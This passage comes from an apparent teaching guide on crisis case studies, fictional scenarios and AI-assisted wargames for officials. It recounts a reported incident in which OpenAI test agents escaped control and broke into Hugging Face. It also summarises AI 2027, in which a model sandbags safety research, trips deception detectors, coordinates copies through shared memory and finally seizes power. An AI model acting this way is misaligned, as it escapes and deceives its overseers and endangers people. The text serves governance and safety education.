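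OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and to clarify who may pause a test or approve restarting it. These plans imply that nobody had settled those questions before July. The invented company in the rehearsal above lost an hour because it hadn't settled them either, whereas OpenAI's staff had six weeks between the May sighting and the break-in.

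A case writer should handle the emails about the employees' warning carefully. According to the newspaper's headline, the company ignored its employees, but the executives did reply. Their reply is the most useful part for teaching because it describes the downside of more caution. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports that the employees were worried about poor monitoring and that the company added no safeguards in response. Staff also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. A spokesman answered that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates the first internal complaints about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. A class needs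 to consider both that executives may have ignored this long history of complaints and that they may have heard many warnings that came to nothing.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had reported the break-in at the company to law enforcement and did not know which AI model was behind it. The company wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. It did not raise the possibility that the break-in came from a developer's own test. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had argued over a similar uncertainty the year before.

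The class can also decide whether Hugging Face should withdraw its complaint now that OpenAI has come forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's intentions were unclear, and that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Hugging Face had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which had offered it special access to models for defending its systems. Other companies might have preferred an official finding about who was responsible. Learners who play Hugging Face's lawyers tend to be in a different position from those who play its customers, so both roles are worth assigning.

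OpenAI disclosed the incident five days after Hugging Face did. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it had no legal duty to do so. The California and New York laws on AI incidents would have applied only if the incident had risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI probably had less choice than that suggests, because Hugging Face had already found traces of an OpenAI system in its own evidence, and OpenAI's involvement might soon have become public anyway.

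The early statements show why a case writer should keep each version with its date. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release". On 28 July it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Tom's Hardware put OpenAI's delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days, but from 11 July to 20 July, the date OpenAI gave, is nine. The difference is small, but a class may base an argument about blame on such a number.

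Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sighting and the alert that stopped the tests. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the engagement. It paid no fee, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They could not question the main model. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

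In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company under investigation decided who would investigate and what they would see. METR acknowledges that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions.

For a case about organisations, METR's scope is a bigger limitation than the six days. It excluded OpenAI's response to the incident, so METR provides independent evidence about the agents but very little about the staff. The account of what on-call staff decided in June and what leaders understood in July comes mainly from OpenAI. State inquiries may change that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve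 documents. A teacher who uses this case in 2027 should check what those inquiries have produced before reusing the 2026 grid.

### Getting used to warning signs

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offers one explanation of why capable people keep going after a warning. She studied how staff at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, treated damage to the rockets' rubber seals. The design allowed for no damage. When some appeared on an early flight, engineers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. The next safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment, so slightly worse damage looked acceptable too.

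Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule or knowingly risk lives. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the forecast cold, but they had to argue against years of paperwork that treated seal damage as normal. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

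Part of this fits OpenAI. An unnamed employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at the company and that staff always tried to patch the gaps. On 27 June responders understood that agents were doing something nobody had planned, and they treated it as part of a test in which odd behaviour was normal.

The analogy is imperfect in several ways, and learners should look for them. At NASA, much the same people reviewed the seals flight after flight and knew their history. OpenAI's leaders in July apparently did not appreciate what another team had seen in May, and people can't get used to a danger they have not recognised. Better communication between teams might have changed OpenAI's decision, but NASA already had extensive files on the seals, and another report in the same style would probably have changed little.

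The seals also stayed broadly the same from one flight to the next, so each safe landing was weak evidence about how they would perform on the next flight. Even so, the landings misled people. Ten harmless escapes by older AI models are weaker evidence about the next escape than ten safe landings were about the next launch, because a new model can do things that its predecessor could not.

A shuttle launch was a single event with a formal review beforehand, whereas the test of 27 June was already running and could continue without a meeting or a signature. Vaughan's main remedy is to examine how an organisation comes to define a risk as acceptable, which assumes that the organisation has a place where it does so.

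The emails may not fit Vaughan's account of NASA. She argued that schedule pressure there worked mostly through habits that staff no longer noticed, and rejected the simpler story that managers knowingly traded safety for time. If The New York Times is right about the executives' reply, OpenAI's leaders did make something like that trade, and said so in writing. Learners will find this harder to see if the teacher introduces the case as an example of normalised deviance. It is better to let them propose their own explanations before bringing in Vaughan's.

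### How people learn from cases

Learners often fail to use a case that would help them. In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

In one experiment, students memorised three stories and then tried to solve a medical problem. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes, so he sends small groups along several roads at once. When the experimenters hinted that a story might help, 92% of students solved the problem, compared with 20% of those who got no hint. Most students in the second group knew a story with a similar solution but didn't connect it with the problem.

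An official who studied the Hugging Face incident in class may have to handle a similar crisis two years later, perhaps involving a hospital system or a power company, with nobody there to give a hint.

Comparing two cases helps students use what the cases teach. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner showed this with contingent contracts, a negotiating technique in which two sides who disagree about the future agree on terms that depend on what happens. For example, if a seller expects high sales and a buyer doubts it, the price can rise with sales. In the researchers' 1999 experiments, people who compared two cases that used the technique were more likely to use it later than people who studied the same cases separately.

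The three researchers published another experiment with management students in 2000. One group read two cases and advised the main character in each. The other group compared the two cases and worked out the principle behind them. All the students then negotiated face to face in a situation that suited the technique. Those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use it. No student in the advice group mentioned a parallel between the cases, although both appeared on the same page. The quality of the principle a student wrote down predicted what that student did in the negotiation, but the quality of a student's advice did not.

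This is awkward for the case method, because most case discussions consist of advising the main character. The written decision in step five protects learners from hindsight, but this evidence suggests it does little to help them recognise a similar case later.

Training was also easier to apply in the experiments than it would be in real work, because the test came soon after the lesson and the technique fitted it exactly. However, a wider review by Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn (2013) also found a benefit. They pooled 57 experiments on comparing cases, many of them about mathematics or science, and found an average gain of about half a standard deviation, enough to move a typical learner from the middle of a group to roughly the 69th percentile. Gains were larger when learners looked for similarities, when the teacher stated the principle after the comparison,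 and when the test came immediately. The last finding is a reason to expect less from a course that officials took two years ago.

For the cases in this section, a good comparison question is "What had to happen for the activity to stop, and who bore the losses from stopping it?" Learners should turn their answers into a general rule that doesn't mention names or technology. The teacher can then present a third situation from another industry and see who applies the rule without a hint.

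### A release that OpenAI stopped

The July incident pairs well with a decision that the same company, OpenAI, made ten weeks later. In late September 2026 it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

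In the meantime, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident and restarted one large training run on 28 August under stricter requirements. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

The most useful contrast is in what happens if nobody acts. On 27 June, a test was running and would continue unless somebody made a case for stopping it. With a blocking evaluation, a model isn't released until it passes, so a person with doubts no longer has to argue successfully for delaying the release. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts works the same way.

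Learners should also consider explanations other than process. By September state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and another incident would have harmed the company much more than it could have expected in June. A model that deceives its users may also be a poor product. To tell whether OpenAI had a strict process or was worried about another incident, an outsider would want to know the pass mark, when OpenAI set it, how far the model fell short and whether any earlier model had passed with a similar score.

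Teaching this case as a success is also difficult because nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it, so the teacher has no outcome to reveal. The downside of stopping is easier to see, and it turned out to be modest because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The people who shelved the model could not count on that. A teacher should stop the story before the decision, give the class the October date and a failing result, and ask how large a shortfall would justify missing the date. Any figure the teacher gives for the shortfall will be invented, and the teacher should note this in the handout.

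### A dismissal that did not last

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 allows a different comparison, because the board clearly had the right to act. It was a non-profit board that controlled the company and could remove its chief executive. On Friday 17 November, four directors did so. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave the public no examples.

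Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed it too. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed. Many employees had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the following Wednesday, Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors lost their seats on the board.

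OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it needed the staff and Microsoft to keep working with the company afterwards. Both could leave and together take with them most of what the board was supposed to control. The on-call staff in June 2026 had nearly the opposite problem. OpenAI could easily have carried out an order to stop one test, but there was no rule about when to give it.

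Teachers need to be careful in explaining why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, because many people remember the episode as a fight over AI safety. OpenAI's new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary that the company published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left, later argued in *The Economist* that the board had been unable to hold the company to its mission and that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably govern themselves. The case should include both accounts, because the company chose what to publish from the review and the former directors were defending their own decision.

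The obvious place to stop this story is Thursday evening, before the announcement. The class can then decide what the board must have ready by the morning. This is a better question than whether Altman deserved to go, because learners don't have the directors' evidence. Someone will suggest a list of specific reasons to show staff, and someone else will suggest calling Microsoft. But giving reasons can lead to lawsuits or expose the people who supplied them, and calling Microsoft gives Altman's allies time to organise. A class that works through these drawbacks may conclude that the board should have prepared longer, or that no amount of preparation would have kept the staff.

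## Writing and using fictional scenarios

A fictional scenario can follow both choices in a release decision, whereas a case study cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. A scenario can also describe a loss of control far worse than any so far. But the writer makes up the consequences, so readers need to know which parts of the story are based on evidence.

### A writing procedure

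1. Pick a decision and the person who has to make it. "Does the company keep using a model that may be deceiving it?" will do. "The future of AI" has no decision in it.
2. Fix the starting facts, such as the date, the leading companies, what their models can do and which laws apply. Write them down before the plot, or it will be tempting to change them later to rescue it.
3. Give each actor a goal and a list of what they know. A minister who knows everything the writer knows will act too wisely.
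4. Write the story in dated steps, and before each one ask what every actor would do next. Dates expose impossible steps, such as a regulator that hires 200 engineers in a month.
5. Split the story into branches at the choice that matters most, and keep everything before that point the same.
6. Mark each step as evidence, assumption or invention.
7. Ask critics which step is the weakest. Asking whether they find the story convincing mostly tests the writing. At least one critic should reject the whole premise.

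In step six, evidence means that something similar has happened or that a measurement supports that part of the story. An assumption is a judgment that informed people could dispute, and an invention is a detail that keeps the story moving. Suppose a company's monitor misses the first sign of an attack while the minister is on holiday, and the deputy waits for the company's report. The miss counts as evidence, because Anthropic's monitor missed simulated attacks in its own tests. The deputy's waiting is an assumption. The holiday is an invention, which does no harm if the story would go the same way without it, but if the disaster happens only because the minister was away, the story depends on a coincidence.

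The AI Futures Project thinks that even a one-page scenario is better than none, and an official could write one in an afternoon.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known fictional scenario about AI, in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. Lifland explains in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

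The writers began with the period up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. The parts on 2025 and 2026 mostly extend trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI systems in the story speed up AI research, which makes the trends much less reliable. The writers also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, among the reviewers. The project also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, which is a good way to carry out step seven.

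The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. OpenBrain then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Detectors for thoughts about deception and takeover also keep going off. Neither finding is proof, and the detectors are prone to false alarms.

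The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to The New York Times, the public is furious, and the White House creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project adds that the people making the choice stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

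In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The government deploys the company's AI across the military and the administration. The AI persuades people to build large numbers of robots, then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the AI Futures Project has the committee vote 6–4 to slow down. Staff lock the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, then question isolated copies and catch them contradicting one another. They shut Agent-4 down and build models that reason in readable English. Humans stay in control, but ten to twenty executives and officials decide what goals the most powerful AI should have.

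The two branches share everything up to the vote, as step five recommends, but the authors wrote the endings differently. They reached the race ending by following whatever seemed most plausible, then wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one, and found it harder. The slowdown ending needs several things to go right after the vote: Agent-4 has to accept losing its shared memory, its copies have to contradict one another, and a better training method has to work within months. The comparison therefore gives a useful list of what else a slowdown would need, but it doesn't show that slowing down leads to safety. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) explores the first item in a story where Agent-4 resists and OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind.

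OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. Only a small group inside the company, a few dozen American officials and a large number of Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so the British learn nothing. New security checks push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they talk to the press. The secrecy is therefore less effective against China, its intended target, than against people who might object. Part of this has already happened, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal OpenAI model.

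**Racing.** China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In August, Chinese diplomats ask for an arms control treaty, but the United States would rather extend its lead. Two months later, the committee hears that the lead is too short for the country to slow down. People who want a lead so that they have time to be careful should say how long it has to be and when they would use it.

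### Critics, and a date that kept moving

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. Rodriguez and Cox say the scenario has had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it for the questions it raises, while noting that nobody can predict the future.

Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the AI Futures Project had underestimated China's chances of catching up and how angry AI hackers would make the public. He also expected a longer gap between an AI that does well on coding tests and one that is good at the job. The group stood by its prediction of a muted public reaction to AI hackers and promised to argue its case on China in more detail.

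A more technical objection concerned the model behind the dates. The model tracked the length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, starting at 15 minutes. In one version, this length took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. These periods add up to 45 months, when the curve predicts an AI that can do tasks of infinite length. The starting point hardly matters, because the curve reaches a full working year in about 34 months from 15 minutes and in about 45 months from 15 billionths of a second. Lifland accepted several corrections, and in July 2025 the authors made their middle estimate for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

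The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* points out that the method used in *AI 2027*, choosing the most plausible next step, produces a story about how things could go fast. For example, suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking five. Two months is always the best guess for the next stage, so the story ends after ten months. But the chance that all five stages take two months is only 8%, and the typical project takes sixteen months.

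The authors knew this. When they published the story, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. Several newspapers compared that most likely year with a newer median and so reported a bigger delay than had occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this error and gives these medians for AGI.

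| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, as work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two men worked on the same story with the same evidence, and when they started their dates were eleven years apart.

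Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's predictions for its first year. They estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction, at about $20 billion a year.

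The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

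Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had implied a chance of under 4% of that much acceleration by November.

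A reader who dismissed the story in January because its date had slipped would have had to reverse that judgment by November. Officials do better to ask what they would do if the events came in two years or in ten, and to start with the preparations common to both answers.

### Several futures instead of one

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios built around two questions. The first is whether AI-run research leads quickly to fully autonomous general AI or progress levels off. The second is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings and begins with a list of its assumptions, so a reader who rejects an assumption can tell what depends on it.

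In the Plateau scenario, companies run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. In one ending the slowdown lasts, and people have time to adapt to cheap, useful AI. In the other, a new training method works after all. An American company releases an open-weight model with safeguards against tampering, but outsiders remove them, and the altered copies lead to a wave of automated hacking. Governments then ban the publication of large models, but the ban doesn't remove the copies already online.

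Progress did not level off in 2026, so Plateau's main path is already wrong. Its second ending is still worth officials reading, because it depends more on open-weight models and weak defences than on progress levelling off. A set of scenarios can still be useful when one of them turns out wrong, but an agency that had read only Plateau would have been badly prepared for 2026.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, builds five scenarios from six uncertainties. It leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes. Leaving out the government's response is sensible in any scenario written for other people to use.

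Working through several scenarios can lead people to overestimate their combined probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts consider several possible futures for countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%, because each future had become easier to believe. Readers of a set of scenarios should divide 100 points among the scenarios and "something else", so that giving more points to one means taking them from another.

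### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project's test of writing a policy into a plausible story, can expose faults besides ignored incentives. A call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may turn out to have no content. A plan to beat China to AGI may not include any steps for after winning. A policy can also miss the main problem. If OpenBrain must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to China, a law that makes companies pay for damage has little influence on the choice. The project accepts that such a law might still help against ordinary misuse or as part of a larger package.

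For example, an invented rule might require a company that uses AI for its own research to tell a national regulator within three days if tests suggest that a model is deceiving the company's staff. The regulator could then suspend the model for 30 days. The table places this rule in the world of *AI 2027*.

| Date in the story | What happens | Basis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain's lawyers decide that only proven deception counts | Evidence: OpenBrain's reading is invented, but real reporting laws had thresholds too high to cover the Hugging Face break-in | List the test results that trigger a report |
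| March 2027 | Managers cut back testing, since a test that nobody runs cannot trigger a report | Assumption | Have outsiders run the tests on a fixed schedule |
| 6 September | Detectors go off. OpenBrain reports this and adds that the detectors are often wrong | Assumption | Agree beforehand how many alarms are too many |
| 9 September | A suspension would use up half of the two-month lead over DeepCent, so the regulator settles for extra monitoring | Assumption | Begin with a cheaper restriction, such as locking the shared memory |
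| 20 September | A spy in the regulator's office copies the report | Invention | Let few people see the technical details |

Without the repairs, the rule leads, about a month earlier, to the same compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes in *AI 2027*. The regulator learns what it needs to know, but acting on it would still require as great a sacrifice as before. The repair for 9 September matters most. In the slowdown ending, locking the shared memory comes first and produces much of the evidence that justifies shutting Agent-4 down. A regulator could order that step without giving up half of the lead.

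The writer then changes the assumptions. If DeepCent is two years behind, 30 days is 4% of the lead, and the original rule might work. If nine alarms in ten are false, the regulator suspends research for 300 days for each real deception it catches, and companies will lobby to abolish the rule. In the second ending of Plateau, the danger comes from altered models that no company controls, so the rule does nothing. Supporters of the policy can then say in which of these futures it is worth having.

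One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that governments don't reliably follow their incentives, and that a personal insult between leaders could change policy more than any calculation. The project's notes partly address this by allowing actors in a story to behave irrationally, as long as the writer gives the reason. Under the rule above, a writer could add a president who suspends Agent-4 out of anger at the chief executive, and mark the step as an invention.

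The AI Futures Project also tested its own policy recommendation by writing it as a scenario. In *AI 2040*, from July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the scenario's term for their agreement, a "verified slowdown". While planning the story, the writers noticed that the two countries would sign before anyone had the technology to check compliance. They added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match.

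They did not find every weakness. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan wins China over with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections don't settle a dispute over who ends up ahead. Friedman seems right that this is the hardest step, and a writer who wants the deal to happen will have trouble seeing how hard it is.

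A policy can survive scrutiny and still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps rule out hopeless bids but isn't enough to win the contract.

### What detail does to judgment

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario happening is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 95% a step, it is about 60%. Other paths may lead to the same disaster, so the disaster can be much more likely than any one scenario that ends in it.

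People tend to think a scenario is more likely when it includes a plausible cause. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance of an event in the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second can't be more likely than the first, because every case of an invasion and a break is also a case of a break. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the longer story and 0.14% for the shorter one. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

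The wording of the question affects how often people make this error. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler gave people a well-known problem of this kind, about a woman called Linda. The error rate was 91% when they ranked the descriptions by probability and 22% when they estimated how many out of 100 such women fitted each description. A teacher could therefore ask, "Out of 100 worlds that start like this one, in how many does the committee vote to slow down?"

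Imagining an event also makes it seem more likely. John Carroll found this in 1978 with people who had pictured one candidate or the other winning the 1976 presidential election. In a study reported in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter gave some householders in Arizona information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. When a company later offered the service, 47% of those asked to imagine it subscribed, compared with 20% of those given information.

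Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine having a disease. When the symptoms were hard to picture, the students thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. A vague scenario about superhuman AI could leave officials less worried than before. There is also a partial remedy for the opposite problem, where explaining an outcome makes it seem too likely. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that it helps to have people explain a different plausible outcome as well. A class that reads the race ending of *AI 2027* should also write half a page in which OpenBrain races and no disaster follows.

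Research on persuasion suggests that labelling a story "fiction" does little to stop it from influencing readers' beliefs. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a girl in a shopping centre. Readers who became absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to its message, for example that psychiatric patients need more supervision, whether the researchers had presented it as fact or fiction. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled experiments on how stories persuade. The correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with it was 0.17 for beliefs and intentions and 0.19 for attitudes. These effects are small, with exposure explaining about 3% of the differences in people's beliefs. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but only five studies had measured it.

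A small average effect on readers can still matter when a story reaches millions of people, including the vice president. Organisers can measure the effect on their own group by asking participants to estimate probabilities before and after reading. Participants whose estimates have doubled should be able to name the step in the story that changed them.

### Can a made-up story be evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in a 2007 essay that fiction can't serve as evidence about the real world. People debating AI kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. They knew the films were fiction, but reasoned as though the events were past cases to learn from. Historical cases carry information about the world because they happened, whereas a screenwriter invents a plot to hold an audience. Adding "of course, it may not happen like that" doesn't solve the problem, because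 people are already discussing the film's scenario and may never consider better ones.

The best reply is that people can learn by working something out as well as by observing it. A mathematical model contains no observations either, but it can show people that their assumptions have consequences they did not expect. The missing inspection technology in *AI 2040* was a discovery of this kind, and nobody had to believe the story to see that its treaty came too early. A story can also refute a claim that something is impossible. If an official insists that no sensible committee would keep using a suspicious AI, a fair answer is a story in which every member has a good reason to keep using it.

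This reply covers only the steps that a reader can check, such as the reasoning that a 30-day suspension uses up half of a two-month lead. Yudkowsky's objection still applies fully to steps that nobody can check, such as whether a superhuman AI could persuade a government to hand over its army. *AI 2027* compares writing such scenes to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Yudkowsky's worry about attention also remains, because a story that is good enough to teach with will crowd out others.

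### Fiction written for officials, and two films

The American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole use fiction to brief the armed forces and call the method "useful fiction". Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war in which China disables American forces partly through sabotaged computer chips. They limited themselves to technologies that already existed or were in development, and give their sources in several hundred endnotes. Singer and Cole say the book led to invitations to brief the White House and the Pentagon, and gave a navy programme for uncrewed ships its name.

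Endnotes serve the same purpose for a scenario's technology as step six does for the whole scenario. They are less useful for supporting claims about what people would do. A source can establish that a chip can hide a back door, but not that China's leaders would start a war. Briefings show that officials paid attention, which doesn't mean they made better decisions afterwards.

There is more evidence of how officials responded to two films from 1983. In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it on 4 June, and a few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Vessey reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government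 computers.

The film prompted the question, but people who had studied the problem for years answered it. The RAND computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about it in 1967 and had also advised the film's writers. A story can bring a problem to the president's attention without necessarily improving the first solution. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which specialises in spying on communications, a leading part in protecting civilian computers too, but Congress took most of that role away in 1987.

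The film *The Day After* shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Reagan saw it on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November. People often credit the film with the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They also say that Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram thanking him, but Meyer has said that the telegram is a myth.

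The case that *The Day After* had a large effect is weak. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he saw the film. In the same diary entry, he treated it as a reason to keep a strong deterrent, and new American missiles arrived in West Germany within days of the broadcast. That November Reagan also had a sobering briefing on the real plans for nuclear war, and a NATO exercise alarmed the Soviet Union, so nobody can separate the film's influence from theirs. Surveys found little change in public opinion on nuclear policy. The film left Reagan with a feeling he already had, whereas after *WarGames* he had put a specific question to a named general, who had to come back with an answer.

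## Using AI systems as players and referees

Most attempts to automate wargames have needed a fixed list of moves for the computer to choose from. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can join exercises in which players may propose any action. They can play a role, adjudicate or write injects. *Rehearsing the Future* describes an exercise about misinformation during an election in which one AI does all three for a single human player.

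### Setting up the three jobs

A model that plays a role needs a written description of the role's goals, powers and red lines, like the private document a human player gets. It also needs a record of earlier turns, because its prompt is its only source of information about the game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built an elaborate version of this setup for simulated nuclear crises. In each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public statement and a private action, which did not have to match. Its memory of the opponent's behaviour faded over time, except for major betrayals.

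A referee prompt should contain the players' plans, the length of the turn and the rules for deciding what succeeds. A prompt for writing an inject should include the story so far and the decision the inject should force. A person should check each inject before the players see it, in case it contradicts something they already know.

Organisers should also log every prompt, response and human correction, along with the exact version of the model. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether a surprising move came from the model or from the wording of the prompt. Even *Thumb on the scale*, a careful test of AI referees, did not record the exact versions of its models, so other researchers may be unable to repeat it.

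### Snow Globe

IQT Labs, part of a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built a free program called Snow Globe to run open-ended wargames. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a "control" program that facilitates the game by sending each player its history and asking what they would do. Each AI player has a persona, a short description of its outlook. Several players can form a team, whose leader merges their answers into one. People can take over any of these roles through a web page.

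The control adjudicates by asking a model to turn the players' plans into a single account of what happens next. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt is enough to bring in events that no player planned.

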